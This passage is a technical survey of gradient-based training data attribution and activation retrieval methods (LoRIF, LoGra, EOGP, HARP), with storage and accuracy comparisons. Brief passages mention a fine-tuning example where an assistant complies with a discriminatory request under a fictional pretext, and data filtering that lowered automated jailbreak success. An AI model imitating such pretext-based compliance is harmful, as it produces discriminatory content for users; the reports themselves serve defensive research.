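EK-FAC scores highest because it doesn't compress gradients. An analyst with a small model and a single batch of queries may be better off recomputing the gradients for 20 hours than building an index.

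Even EK-FAC's 0.394 is far from 1, and randomness in training explains little of that gap. *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution* (Vary, Mousavi-Hosseini and Grosse, 2026) shows that this randomness lowers a measured Pearson correlation by a factor of √(1 + ν/R), where R is the number of models trained per subset and ν is the ratio of the variance due to training randomness to the variance due to the choice of data. The paper's estimate of ν is 0.39 for GPT-2 on a smaller Wikipedia dataset, so with five models per subset the correlation falls by only about 4%.

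The storage column leaves out the curvature data because its size does not grow with the number of training examples. On GPT-2, with f = 4 and r = 4,096, the matrices V_r for all layers have about 22 billion entries, or 40 GiB at two bytes each, which is more than twice the size of the stored factors. LoGra's curvature matrices at f = 16 would take about 5 GiB. Including curvature data for both methods reduces LoRIF's storage advantage at an LDS of about 0.21 from nearly ninefold to less than threefold. With millions of training examples, the stored gradients would again take up most of the storage.

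### Why many coarse dimensions beat fewer exact ones

Li and colleagues also switched off the factorization while keeping the truncated decomposition, which separates the loss from rank-c storage from the other losses:

| f | r | Factors | Storage | LDS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 16,384 | none | 2,298 GiB | 0.388 |
| 4 | 16,384 | c = 32 | 511 GiB | 0.343 |
| 4 | 16,384 | c = 16 | 256 GiB | 0.306 |
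| 4 | 4,096 | none | 2,298 GiB | 0.353 |
| 4 | 4,096 | c = 1 | 17 GiB | 0.207 |
| 16 | 2,048 | none | 144 GiB | 0.208 |
| 16 | 2,048 | c = 1 | 4 GiB | 0.139 |

Without factorization, the sketch at f = 4 almost matches EK-FAC, so a two-sided projection of that size loses very little accuracy. Rank-one storage loses 41% of the LDS at f = 4 and 33% at f = 16, but it also reduces storage by factors of 138 and 35, respectively. Using some of the saved space for a larger k more than makes up for the loss. The rank-one index at f = 4 has the same LDS as the unfactored one at f = 16 and takes up less than an eighth of the space.

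This is surprising because the rank-one factors lose most of each projected gradient. On GPT-2, they keep about 38% of its squared length in attention layers and 30% in MLP layers, so the stored matrix typically has a cosine of only about 0.6 with the matrix it replaces.

Part of the explanation is that, at rank one, storage grows with d_out + d_in while k grows with their product, so doubling the storage quadruples k. For GPT-2's largest layers, 960 numbers describe a rank-one matrix with 147,456 entries. LoGra at f = 32 stores 2,304 numbers for the same layer and projects to only 2,304 dimensions.

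When k is below the effective dimension, the projection also merges many directions, and storing the result exactly does not separate them. Li and colleagues write that a larger k expands the space in which attribution takes place, whereas a larger c only improves the reconstruction within a space already chosen.

Random error in the two-sided projection also favors the larger projection. For a gradient that is a single outer product, the squared length of the sketch has a standard deviation of about 33% with 96 and 24 rows on the two sides (f = 32), and 11% with 768 and 192 rows (f = 4). Rank-one storage keeps only the strongest outer product of each gradient, so the larger projection at least represents that one accurately.

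Li and colleagues therefore recommend making k as large as possible before raising c. They then raise r until accuracy levels off or memory runs out. Truncating the decomposition lowers accuracy only slightly at small k. At f = 16 with c = 1, the LDS was 0.139 with truncation and 0.141 with the full curvature matrix. At f = 4, the full matrix didn't fit in memory.

Some of the difference in LDS between LoRIF and LoGra may come from the ridge term λ, which Li and colleagues set differently for the two methods without tuning it for each. For LoGra, they used a tenth of the average eigenvalue in each layer. For LoRIF, they used a tenth of the average over the top r eigenvalues, which is larger and changes with r. Their released code instead uses half the average over all eigenvalues, which they found more stable.

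### Removing one example at a time

Li and colleagues also tested how well the scores predict the effect of removing a single example. They trained GPT-2 on 1,024 texts, then retrained it 50 times, leaving out a different randomly chosen text each time. They repeated this with 50 random seeds, for 2,550 training runs in total. Within a seed, every run used the same starting weights and data order, so the missing text was the only difference.

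The rank correlation between the predicted and actual effects of the 50 removals, averaged over queries, was 0.397 for LoRIF and 0.365 for LoGra, with 95% confidence intervals of about ±0.012. This is direct evidence that the scores track real effects, but under favorable conditions. LoRIF used rank c = 32 rather than c = 1, the training set was tiny, and both methods averaged their scores over 50 trained models.

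The difference was smaller in a test on the full training set with ten queries. Removing the top-ranked 25% of texts for a query raised the model's perplexity on that query by 13.1 with LoRIF's ranking and 12.7 with LoGra's. For removals of the top 10% or less, the difference between the methods was within the margin of error.

### Models with 7 and 70 billion parameters

For larger models, Li and colleagues used public checkpoints and searched only the fine-tuning data, which had 2.2 million examples for OLMo-3-7B and 3.8 million for Apertus-70B. The queries were each model's own answers to 1,000 prompts. Retraining models of this size was not feasible, so they measured the tail-patch score.

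| Model | Method | f | Storage | Query time | Tail-patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-3-7B | Similarity of last activations | | 17 GiB | 7 s | 0.144% |
| | Plain gradient product | 128 | 1,639 GiB | 781 s | 0.411% |
| | LoGra | 128 | 1,639 GiB | 782 s | 0.546% |
| | LoRIF, rank one | 128 | 81 GiB | 36 s | 0.495% |
| | LoRIF, rank one | 16 | 647 GiB | 470 s | 0.986% |
| Apertus-70B | LoGra | 512 | 1,815 GiB | 1,088 s | 0.177% |
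| | LoRIF, rank one | 256 | 334 GiB | 223 s | 0.262% |
| | LoRIF, rank one | 64 | 1,335 GiB | 844 s | 0.391% |

At f = 128 on OLMo, rank-one storage makes the index 20 times smaller, and the loss in tail-patch score is within the margin of error. At f = 16, the score is 1.8 times LoGra's. Storing exact projected gradients at f = 16 would take about 100 TiB. The method suits Apertus particularly well because rank-one factors keep 55% to 74% of the squared length of its projected gradients.

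These tail-patch scores are not comparable with TrackStar's or between the two models. Chang and colleagues took a separate training step for each retrieved example. Li and colleagues trained on all the retrieved examples in one step, a procedure that *Learning to Weight Parameters for Training Data Attribution* (2025) also describes. They used 8 examples for OLMo and 48 for Apertus, and tuned the learning rates by hand. On GPT-2, where they could compute both measures, gradient methods with a higher LDS also had higher tail-patch scores. Nobody has checked whether this holds at 7 or 70 billion parameters.

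Li and colleagues also had a language model, Claude Haiku 4.5, rate how relevant each method's top result was to the query, from 1 to 5. On OLMo, LoRIF averaged 3.04, activation similarity 2.83 and LoGra 2.49. Activation similarity scored higher than LoGra, although training on the texts it retrieved raised the queries' probability much less. The judge still rated 18% of LoRIF's top results on OLMo completely irrelevant, compared with 32% of LoGra's.

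In one case, the gradient methods found a training example that activation similarity missed. LoRIF and LoGra both ranked it first for many queries on sensitive subjects such as verbal abuse and legal negligence. In the example, a user asks for a discriminatory monologue under a fictional pretext, and the assistant adds a disclaimer and then complies. Li and colleagues suggest that the model learned this pattern, but they did not check by retraining it without the example.

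LoRIF does little to reduce the time needed to build the index. On OLMo, building it took 72 hours at f = 16, compared with 68 hours for LoGra. The faster queries make up for the extra four hours after about 46 batches of 1,000 queries. To limit the build time, Li and colleagues cut examples off after 1,024 tokens for OLMo and 512 for Apertus, so the index omits the later parts of long answers. They have not tested LoRIF on a full pretraining set. In later tests by Heo and colleagues, their own method, EOGP, did better than LoRIF at equal storage.

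Reddy, Abbas and colleagues (2026), in *Follow the Gradient*, reduced the compute needed for indexing by backpropagating through only the last four transformer blocks of a 0.6-billion-parameter model. With rank-one factors, they indexed 939,343 fine-tuning examples in about an hour on eight H100 GPUs. They also dropped the curvature correction, arguing that they needed only a ranking. That argument is weak because the correction also changes the ranking. On OLMo, the plain gradient product had a lower tail-patch score than LoGra.

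Reddy and colleagues found that their simplified scores were still useful for filtering training data. They removed the 20% of examples whose gradients best matched those of unsafe responses, then fine-tuned Qwen3-1.7B on the rest. An automated jailbreak attack succeeded 37% of the time, compared with 47.7% after training on all the data and 47.3% when a language model chose which 20% to remove.

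## EOGP: learned directions and one-bit storage

LoRIF stores each projected gradient more compactly but, like most of the methods so far, projects onto random directions. Choosing random directions requires no data, but each stored number then mixes directions that matter for influence with many that don't. EOGP (eigenbasis-corrected one-bit gradient projection), which Heo and colleagues introduced in September 2026, learns its directions from the training gradients and stores each coordinate as a single bit. Earlier methods had tried these two ideas separately.

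### Earlier learned directions and low-precision storage

*Scaling Up Influence Functions* (Schioppa et al., 2021) used the Arnoldi iteration to find the Hessian's eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues, then projected every gradient onto them. The Hessian is diagonal in that basis, so applying its inverse takes one division per coordinate.

They tested the method by corrupting some training examples and checking whether these had unusually high influence scores on themselves. On a translation model with ten directions, the area under the precision-recall curve was 0.478 for Arnoldi and 0.313 for random projection. On a digit classifier with 100 directions, random projection scored slightly higher, 0.939 against 0.929. The random baseline had no curvature correction, so neither result isolates the effect of learning the directions. Each learned direction has as many entries as the model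 has parameters, and Choe and colleagues ran out of GPU memory when they tried the method on models with over a billion parameters. Their own PCA initialization for LoGra needs much less memory, but it did not beat random directions on GPT-2.

*LESS* (Xia, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) selects fine-tuning data for a target task. It keeps the random directions but projects from a much smaller space. It attaches LoRA adapters, small trainable matrices with less than 2% as many parameters as the model, and trains them briefly on 5% of the data. It then projects each example's adapter gradient to 8,192 numbers and compares it with the target task's gradient by cosine similarity, without an inverse curvature matrix. Llama-2-7B averaged 49.3% on three benchmarks after fine-tuning on the 5% of examples that LESS ranked highest, compared with 46.0% for a random 5%.

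The LESS index for 270,000 examples was about 17 GB. *QLESS* (Ananta, Adilazuarda et al., 2025) reduced this by storing each number with fewer bits. The table gives average benchmark accuracy after fine-tuning on the selected 5% of examples.

| Bits per number | Index | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 (LESS) | 16.54 GB | 66.22% | 71.30% |
| 2 | 2.07 GB | 65.81% | 71.15% |
| 1 | 1.03 GB | 65.93% | 70.72% |
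| Random selection | | 64.71% | 70.35% |

This is a weak test because random selection does nearly as well. On Llama-2-7B, where selection made more difference, one-bit storage scored 48.46%, sixteen-bit storage 47.80% and random selection 43.94%. One bit per number seems enough for choosing the top 5%, a much easier task than finding the twenty most influential documents.

One-bit storage can work better than two-bit storage. The two-bit version rounds each entry to −1, 0 or 1 times the largest magnitude, so entries smaller than half that magnitude become zero. If the 8,192 entries are roughly Gaussian, about 95% of them do. The one-bit version has no zero, so it keeps the sign of every entry.

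### Half-whitened principal components

Heo and colleagues asked which k numbers an analyst should store for each training example without knowing the future queries. Their answer starts by splitting the inverse curvature matrix evenly between the two gradients:

t_i = (H + λI)^(−1/2) g_i and q = (H + λI)^(−1/2) g_q

This step, called half-whitening, divides each gradient's component along a direction with curvature λ_j by √(λ_j + λ), so the influence score becomes a plain inner product, qᵀt_i. TrackStar splits its curvature matrix in the same way. *Under the Influence* (2026) also starts from this inner product but compresses the gradients with random projections.

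Half-whitening can change which directions principal component analysis (PCA) keeps. PCA finds the directions where a set of vectors is largest on average. Suppose λ = 0.1 and the training gradients have an average squared size of 60 along a direction with curvature 100, and of 1 along a direction with curvature 1. (Average squared size and curvature can differ unless H is the empirical Fisher matrix.) PCA would keep the first direction if applied to the raw gradients. After half-whitening, the average squared sizes are 0.60 and 0.91, so PCA would keep the second.

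To compare compression methods, Heo and colleagues consider every linear scheme that stores Vᵀg_i and estimates influence as g_qᵀMVᵀg_i, where V and M are d × k matrices. For each training example, they take the largest squared error over all queries whose influence score with themselves is at most 1. (Without a limit on the query's size, the error could be arbitrarily large.) They then average this worst-case error over the training examples. The best scheme keeps the top k principal components of the half-whitened training gradients, and the proof is short:

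1. Rewrite the error in half-whitened form, as qᵀ(I − R)t_i, where R is a matrix of rank at most k.
2. The worst query of length 1 points in exactly the direction of the leftover vector (I − R)t_i. The worst-case squared error is therefore the squared length of that vector.
3. Among matrices with the same range as R, the orthogonal projection onto that range leaves the shortest leftover vectors, so only projections need considering.
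4. By a classical theorem, the k-dimensional subspace that leaves the least behind on average is the one spanned by the top k principal components. The remaining error is the sum of the other eigenvalues of the average of t_i t_iᵀ.

The theorem also covers methods that project with a random sketch P and compute the curvature matrix after projection. These methods correspond to V = Pᵀ and M = Pᵀ(PHPᵀ + λI)⁻¹, so none that uses k numbers can have a lower worst-case error for the same H and λ.

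If H is also the average of g_i g_iᵀ, the eigenvalues in step 4 are λ_j/(λ_j + λ), and their sum is the effective dimension. In the earlier example with curvatures of 1/j² and λ = 0.0001, this sum is 155. Keeping the top 155 directions leaves 36% of the sum as error, keeping 500 leaves 11%, and keeping 1,550 leaves 3%. So k still needs to exceed the effective dimension when the directions are learned. For a random sketch, Hu and colleagues recommend a k of 10 to 100 times that dimension.

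The criterion isn't quite what an analyst wants, because the worst query may be one that nobody would ask. If the analyst knows roughly what the queries will look like, directions chosen for those queries can do better. Averaging over training examples also gives little weight to rare ones. If one document in a million has a gradient unlike any other, PCA may drop its direction, and the document's score would then be close to zero even for the query it influences most. This matters more to an analyst looking for one poisoned document than to one looking for broad patterns.

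### How EOGP builds its index

PCA on the full gradients of a large language model is impractical, so EOGP approximates it separately in each linear layer:

1. **Choose a subspace.** EOGP rotates the layer's gradient into the EK-FAC eigenbasis, keeps the m coordinates with the largest corrected eigenvalues, and divides each by √(λ_j + λ). For the OLMo 2 models, m is 262,144.
2. **Refine it.** PCA on these coordinates, fitted to 10,000 training conversations for OLMo 2, finds the best k directions within the subspace. A typical k is 2,048.
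3. **Store signs.** For each training example, EOGP stores the sign of each of the k coordinates and one scale for the layer, the average absolute value of the coordinates.

In step 1, EOGP ranks each pair of an input direction and an output direction by the pair's own eigenvalue. Unlike LoGra's PCA initialization, it therefore does not discard steep pairs while keeping flatter ones.

Step 2 corrects for correlations that EK-FAC ignores. For example, if two of the m coordinates are always equal, PCA replaces them with a single coordinate √2 times as large, which leaves room to store another coordinate. Heo and colleagues prove that the average error on the training gradients is never larger with PCA than with the top k EK-FAC coordinates. In an ablation on the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2, the PCA step also improved agreement with the uncompressed ranking at every storage budget.

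For example, suppose the coordinates in step 3 are 3, −1, 0.5 and −1.5. Their average absolute value is 1.5, so the stored version amounts to 1.5, −1.5, 1.5 and −1.5. The query stays at full precision. If its coordinates are 1, −2, 1 and 0, the true inner product is 5.5 and the estimate is 6.

At k = 2,048, a layer's signs take 256 bytes and its scale takes 2, or 258 bytes in total. The 32-billion-parameter OLMo 2 has 448 such layers, so storing one training example's compressed gradient takes about 116 KB. The uncompressed gradient takes 62 GB, over half a million times as much.

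A variant, EOGP-R, replaces PCA with the subsampled randomized Hadamard transform. Its starting subspace is still learned, but the final k directions are random. The transform needs no fitted matrix and far less arithmetic than PCA. For m = 262,144 and k = 2,048, PCA takes about 540 million multiplications per layer and example, while the Hadamard transform takes about 5 million additions and subtractions. Heo and colleagues intend EOGP-R for keeping more coordinates per layer, up to 32,768.

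### What is lost with one bit per coordinate

The theory of one-bit sketches is most developed for random projections. *QJL* (2024) proves that if only one of two vectors is reduced to signs after a Gaussian projection, a suitable scale makes the estimated inner product correct on average. For two unit vectors with cosine ρ, the variance of the estimate is (π/2 − ρ²)/k, compared with (1 + ρ²)/k at full precision. For nearly perpendicular vectors, a one-bit sketch needs 1.57 times as many coordinates to match the accuracy of a full-precision sketch. Each coordinate takes one bit instead of the 16 bits of a half-precision number, so the index shrinks to about a tenth of its size.

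This advantage can disappear with faster projections. Smola (2026), in *One-Bit Estimators via the Balanced Fast Johnson–Lindenstrauss Transform*, shows that taking signs after a sparse projection introduces a bias that does not shrink as k grows. The bias is larger when a few coordinates dominate the vector. Spreading the vector out first with a Hadamard transform reduces the bias, as does using more nonzero entries per row. Smola's theorems don't directly cover EOGP, whose PCA directions are not random, or EOGP-R, which samples coordinates instead of multiplying by a sparse Gaussian matrix.

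EOGP's scale minimizes the squared error of the stored vector, but *TurboQuant* (2025) points out that at low precision this goal conflicts with making inner products correct on average. If a layer's coordinates are roughly Gaussian, EOGP's estimate of a vector's inner product with itself is only 2/π, or 64%, of the true value. This factor depends on how uneven the coordinates are, so it can differ between layers and between examples, and those differences can change the ranking. EOGP's scores are therefore not reliable estimates of how much the loss would change.

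How much one-bit storage distorts the scores depends heavily on what the bits encode. Heo and colleagues computed each method's scores on GPT-2 twice with the same projection, once from 16-bit numbers and once from single bits. The table gives the median correlation between the two sets of scores for each size of the one-bit version.

| Method | 12 KB per example | 24 KB | 96 KB |
|---|---|---|---|
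| EOGP | 0.902 | 0.890 | 0.919 |
| LoRIF | 0.820 | 0.823 | 0.822 |
| LoGra, PCA start | 0.750 | 0.570 | −0.355 |
| LoGra, random start | 0.604 | 0.447 | 0.086 |
| GraSS | 0.330 | 0.079 | −0.205 |

For LoGra and GraSS, one-bit storage gets worse as the sketch grows, and at 96 KB it makes the scores useless. Heo and colleagues suggest that half-whitening protects EOGP by making the coordinates more equal in size, so that replacing every size with the average loses less information, but they did not test this explanation separately.

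EOGP benefits from storing each coordinate less precisely to make room for more coordinates. On the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2, one-bit and 16-bit versions with the same number of coordinates agreed about equally well with the uncompressed ranking. With the same storage, the one-bit version did better because it had room for more coordinates. *Influence Functions for Scalable Data Attribution in Diffusion Models* (2024) reported a milder version of this result, in which storing gradients with 8 bits per number barely changed the ranking, while low-rank compression changed it more. Gradients in diffusion models average over many noise samples, so they lack the low-rank structure that LoRIF relies on.

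### Tests on GPT-2 with retraining

The strongest evidence for EOGP comes from GPT-2 fine-tuned on a small set of Wikipedia articles. Heo and colleagues compared the methods' LDS at equal storage budgets, from 12 to 1,536 KB per example. EOGP had a higher LDS at 96 KB than LoGra, GraSS or LoRIF at 1,536 KB. At 384 KB, its LDS was close to that of uncompressed K-FAC influence scores, which use 162 MB per example.

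Heo and colleagues also summed each method's scores over 50 queries, removed the 50 to 300 training texts with the highest totals, and fine-tuned GPT-2 again with five random seeds. Perplexity on those queries rose more with EOGP than with the other compressed methods. Because the scores were summed, this experiment shows that EOGP finds texts that matter to the queries as a group, but doesn't show that it finds the right texts for any one query.

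The comparison may favor EOGP somewhat. LoGra used the same relative ridge strength as EOGP, a tenth of the average eigenvalue, although the best ridge can differ between methods and sketch sizes. The LoRIF baseline kept only 256 curvature directions per layer, whereas Li and colleagues used between 2,048 and 16,384 for GPT-2 on a larger Wikipedia dataset. The sixteenfold difference in storage is too large to dismiss because of these choices, but the exact factor might not hold with better-tuned baselines.

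One-bit storage does not explain all of EOGP's advantage. When every method stored 16-bit numbers, EOGP still had the highest LDS at the larger budgets.

### Agreement with EK-FAC on larger models

Heo and colleagues measured how well each method reproduced EK-FAC's uncompressed ranking of 1,000 fine-tuning examples, using OLMo 2 models with 1, 7, 13 and 32 billion parameters. At equal storage, EOGP agreed with EK-FAC more closely than the other methods did, and its lead was largest when storage was small. With less than 16 KB per example, it was competitive with methods that used over 100 times as much. For the 32-billion-parameter model, agreement was still rising at the largest storage sizes tested.

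This comparison favors EOGP by design, because EOGP takes both its half-whitening and its starting subspace from EK-FAC. As m and k grow, its 16-bit version converges to the reference ranking. LoGra computes curvature from its own sketches, so it would converge to a different ranking, which might predict the results of retraining just as well.

Heo and colleagues offer two pieces of evidence against this concern. First, they gave LoGra and GraSS the same EK-FAC half-whitening before projection, again on the 7-billion-parameter model. EOGP still agreed with the reference much more closely than either method did. The half-whitened versions of LoGra and GraSS generally did worse than the originals, perhaps because curvature computed after projection captures how the projected coordinates vary together. Sharing the reference's curvature is therefore not enough to produce EOGP's advantage. But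 EOGP also uses EK-FAC to choose which directions to keep, and this test does not remove that overlap with the reference.

The paper's other evidence is that LDS on GPT-2 correlates with agreement with EK-FAC (0.95 for NDCG@20 and 0.84 for the whole ranking). But most of the 28 configurations are the same few methods at different storage budgets. More storage tends to improve both measures, which alone would produce a high correlation. So EOGP could still agree with EK-FAC more closely than its LDS would justify. The GPT-2 retraining results are better evidence because LDS does not depend on EK-FAC.

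A method that matches EK-FAC also reproduces its mistakes. In *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3.5-4B on invented facts, so they knew which documents taught each fact. With one document per fact, EK-FAC ranked that document first 70% of the time. With 50 documents per fact, only 45% of them were among EK-FAC's top 50. On a task with invented sorting rules, no gradient method found more than 32%.

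Yu and colleagues traced many of these failures to useful tokens getting lost among irrelevant ones. They raised recall by 35 to 72 percentage points by switching to log-odds gradients, which don't vanish when the model is confident, and scoring each document by its top tokens. An EOGP index could also use log-odds gradients, but picking out the top tokens would be harder because EOGP sums over a document's tokens before storing anything.

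### The cost of the shared matrices

The 116 KB per example excludes the matrices that all examples share. For the 32-billion-parameter model at k = 2,048, the PCA matrix takes about 1 GB per layer, or 481 GB in total. For a fine-tuning dataset of 2 million examples, the shared matrices would take up about twice as much space as the stored signs and scales, but for 100 million examples they would add only about 4%. Reducing k to 256 cuts the matrices to 60 GB in total and the storage per example to 15 KB.

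Fitting the PCA matrices took 18.4 minutes on one B200 GPU, not counting the time to fit EK-FAC and compute the gradients of the 10,000 conversations. Fitting the matrices also requires about 2.3 TB of temporary disk space to store each conversation's m coordinates at two bytes per number.

After that, adding an example to the index takes 0.247 seconds, slightly less than the 0.278 seconds LoGra needs. At this rate, 100 million examples would take one B200 about 286 days. Indexing a dataset large enough to make the shared matrices negligible therefore requires many GPUs.

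The PCA matrices also slow down individual queries. Processing 100 queries against 1,000 stored examples took 60 seconds, including loading the matrices. This averages 0.6 seconds per query, but even a single query requires loading all 481 GB. EOGP-R doesn't use the PCA matrices, so it is more practical for smaller datasets or occasional queries, provided that its random final step is accurate enough at the chosen k.

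## HARP: searching stored activations by similarity

An analyst who wants to know what a model represents at one point in a text can search activations instead of gradients. They run the model over a large collection of text, store each token's activation at one layer with the surrounding words, and look up the stored activations closest to a target. If the nearest ones all come from passages about coal mining, the target probably encodes something about coal mining. The search compares inner products and doesn't invert a curvature matrix, so a sketch only has to approximately preserve inner products, which the Johnson-Lindenstrauss lemma covers.

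In *Retrieval is Enough*, Balasubramanian and Feizi (2026) built HARP (Hypothesis-driven Agentic Retrieval and Probing), which searches stored activations by similarity. They wanted to know whether compute-intensive trained tools for interpreting activations find anything that a search through stored examples would miss.

### The store and the agent

HARP stores activations from about 3,900 documents in the Pile, a public collection of web pages, code, scientific papers and other text. Google's open model Gemma 2 9B processes the documents in chunks of 1,024 tokens, and HARP saves every token's activation at a layer about three quarters of the way through the model. This gives 26 million vectors, each stored with a snippet of text that marks the token it came from.

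Before storing a vector, HARP subtracts the average activation, which it estimates from a sample of 2 million. For each search, it removes the query's components along the top ten principal components of the stored vectors, because these mostly reflect generic variation rather than content. Changing only the query is enough for exact inner products, because a stored vector's component in a direction has no effect once that direction is removed from the query. This leaves the stored vectors complete for later calculations. HARP can also skip results whose marked token is punctuation or a common word such as "the".

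An agent based on GPT-4o-mini runs the searches. It sees the retrieved snippets but never the text that produced the target activation. To list the concepts in a target a, it works in a loop:

1. Retrieve about ten of the nearest stored activations and look for a common theme.
2. Average the vectors that share the theme, subtract the average of some that don't, and scale the result to a direction u of length 1.
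3. Remove that direction from the target: a′ = a − (a·u)u.
4. Search again with a′. If the theme has disappeared from the results, keep the concept and look for another. Otherwise, rebuild the concept from other examples or as a subspace of three to five directions.

In one example, the agent finds song content in an activation, removes it, and then finds artists, music charts and production credits.

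### Results against trained methods

Balasubramanian and Feizi compared HARP with two trained tools, a sparse autoencoder and an activation oracle. A sparse autoencoder is a network that learns to express each activation as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary, and a language model then labels each direction. The autoencoder they used was trained on about a billion activations, roughly forty times as many as HARP stores. An activation oracle is a language model fine-tuned to answer questions about an activation inserted into its input.

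For concept discovery, each method named five main concepts from the average activation of a passage. The passages came from 200 congressional bill summaries and 200 short Wikipedia texts. A language model rated how important each concept was to the passage and how well the five together covered it. HARP scored highest on both measures for both datasets. Balasubramanian and Feizi report coverage gains of 1.9 and 1.6 times, apparently over the autoencoder and the oracle respectively. Of the oracle's later concepts, 24% on bills and 31% on Wikipedia were near-duplicates of earlier ones, compared with less than about 10% for HARP.

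HARP initially failed on the bills because its store contained too little legal text for any nearby activation to capture what a bill was about. Performance recovered once Balasubramanian and Feizi indexed a small set of other legal documents, whereas either of the trained tools would have needed retraining. But they added these documents after seeing the failure, which adapted HARP's store to the test and left the competing tools unchanged. The failure is also easy to miss, because a nearest-neighbor search returns results even when nothing in the store is relevant.

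These are the results on the other tasks:

| Task | HARP | Oracle | Autoencoder | Does HARP search its store? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting a concept, all texts (AUC) | 0.892 | 0.877 | 0.704 | no |
| Detecting a concept, hard cases only (AUC) | 0.856 | 0.756 | 0.693 | no |
| Steering toward a concept (0 to 2) | 0.20 | | 0.02 | apparently not |
| Guessing a secret word | 73% | 80% | 51% | yes |
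| Guessing the user's assumed gender | 94% | 91% | 72% | no |

AUC is the chance that a text with the concept scores higher than a text without it. In the hard cases, the text without the concept is on a closely related topic. To detect a concept, HARP's agent writes 25 pairs of sentences that differ only in the concept, runs them through the model, and uses the difference between the two average activations as a direction. This method does not use the 26 million vectors, so its success supports an old technique that takes little compute rather than retrieval. The comparison with the oracle is also uneven, because HARP uses the highest score of any token in the text, while the oracle receives a single activation averaged over the whole completion.

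The secret-word task tests retrieval directly, using 20 fine-tuned versions of the model, each trained to hint at one word without saying it. After a prompt such as "Hint me", HARP takes one activation from the marker that opens a turn, searches once, and guesses the word from the snippets. Related guesses, such as "music" for "song", count as correct. The paper's abstract lists this among the tasks on which HARP outperforms both competitors, but the oracle did better. HARP still came within seven percentage points of the oracle with a single search and no training.

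### What HARP's index compresses

HARP is not evidence for random sketches, because its projections are deterministic and every stored vector keeps its full number of coordinates. The projections remove the directions of the top principal components and of the concepts that the agent has found. HARP stores each number at lower precision and, depending on the index, compresses the codes that guide the search.

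Storing numbers in 16 bits instead of 32 had no measurable effect on retrieval. For the search, Balasubramanian and Feizi name *DiskANN* (Subramanya, Devvrit and colleagues, 2019), an index that avoids comparing the query with every stored vector. It keeps short codes in memory and full vectors on a solid-state drive. The codes come from product quantization, which cuts each vector into blocks and replaces each block with the number of the most similar entry in a learned codebook. A graph links each vector to others, mostly similar ones. The search moves through this graph toward the query, using the codes to decide where to go next, and reads the full vector of each point it visits. The final ranking uses the full vectors, so errors in the codes can make the search miss neighbors but don't affect the order of those it finds.

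This second comparison, which uses the full vectors, greatly improves accuracy. On a billion image descriptors with 128 numbers each, an index that relied on 32-byte codes found the true nearest neighbor at most 62.74% of the time. With the same amount of memory, Subramanya and colleagues' index found it more than 95% of the time in under 3.5 milliseconds. Locality-sensitive hashing, which groups vectors by randomly chosen hash functions, has near-optimal worst-case guarantees. The researchers did not use it because it ignores how the data are distributed and performs worse than graph indexes on real datasets.

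HARP's exact setup is unclear. Balasubramanian and Feizi do not report the size of the codes, which can be set in Milvus, the database HARP runs on. According to SNIA (2025), a storage-industry association, larger codes give higher recall but use more memory. Balasubramanian and Feizi do report values for *nlist* (1,024) and *nprobe* (10), but Apache Paimon's *Index selection guide* assigns these settings to a different family of indexes. Indexes in that family divide the vectors into *nlist* clusters and search only the *nprobe* clusters closest to the query, which here would be about 1% of the store. Without a comparison against exact search, we don't know how many close neighbors HARP misses.

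### What a random sketch would save and cost

*Gemma 2* (Gemma Team, 2024) gives the width of the 9-billion-parameter model as 3,584. At two bytes per number, each activation takes 7,168 bytes, and 26 million of them take 186 GB. A random projection to k = 512 would reduce this to 27 GB. The text snippets and the index's graph take extra space in either case.

Projecting an activation takes little compute, unlike projecting a gradient. A dense 512 × 3,584 matrix has 1.8 million entries and fits in 4 MB. Applying it takes 1.8 million multiplications per token, while the model performs several billion to produce the activation. A count sketch or a fast transform is therefore unnecessary.

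Sketching makes the similarity estimates less accurate. The estimated cosine of two unrelated activations has a standard deviation of 1/√512, or about 0.044, by the variance formula for inner products. The highest estimate among 26 million unrelated activations would then be about 0.24, enough to hide a real neighbor with a cosine of 0.2. The sketch can also reverse the order of close neighbors. It does so about 30% of the time if two stored activations have cosines of 0.80 and 0.78 with the query and are otherwise unrelated. These reversals hardly matter to an agent that reads ten snippets and looks for a theme, but they do matter if the analyst wants the single closest passage.

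Locality-sensitive hashing is a more compact version of the same idea. *When Is 0.1% Enough?* (2026) credits random-hyperplane hashing to a 2002 paper by Charikar. Each bit is the sign of one coordinate of a Gaussian sketch, which shows which side of a random hyperplane the vector lies on. Two vectors at an angle of θ radians differ in a fraction θ/π of their bits on average, so counting the differing bits gives an estimate of the angle. With k bits, the error in the cosine is about π/(2√k) for nearly perpendicular vectors.

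| Stored for each activation | Bytes | 26 million activations | Error for unrelated pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full vector, 16 bits per number | 7,168 | 186 GB | only rounding |
| Sketch, k = 512, 16 bits per number | 1,024 | 27 GB | 0.044 |
| Sketch, k = 128, 16 bits per number | 256 | 6.7 GB | 0.088 |
| 512 signs | 64 | 1.7 GB | 0.069 |
| 8,192 signs | 1,024 | 27 GB | 0.017 |

At 27 GB, storing many signs is more accurate than storing fewer numbers at higher precision, much as Heo and colleagues found for gradients. An index could also use the signs to pick a few thousand candidates and then rank those by their full vectors, as DiskANN does with its codes. This would save memory but not disk space.

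An analyst could instead use the saved space to cover more documents. The 186 GB that hold 26 million full activations would hold 182 million sketches with k = 512. When HARP failed on legal text, having seven times as many documents to search would probably have helped more than having exact distances to irrelevant ones.

HARP's agent still needs some full vectors. A sketch can replace an activation in searches and averages, but a steering direction must have all 3,584 coordinates. If the store kept only sketches and a record of where each activation came from, the program could rerun the model on the source documents to recover the few activations the agent needs to combine.

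### Why centering must come first

The error of 0.044 assumes centered vectors. Suppose instead that every activation is a shared mean m of length 10 plus an individual part of length 1. If the query is m + v and a stored activation is m + u_i, their inner product is

m·m + m·v + m·u_i + v·u_i.

The first two terms are the same for every stored activation, so they don't affect the ranking. The last term is the similarity the analyst wants. The term m·u_i distorts the ranking even without compression, because it doesn't depend on what is distinctive about the query. If u_i has a cosine of 0.1 with the mean, this term adds 1 to the score, as much as a perfect match between v and u_i would. Such activations rank highly for almost any query, which is why HARP centers its vectors.

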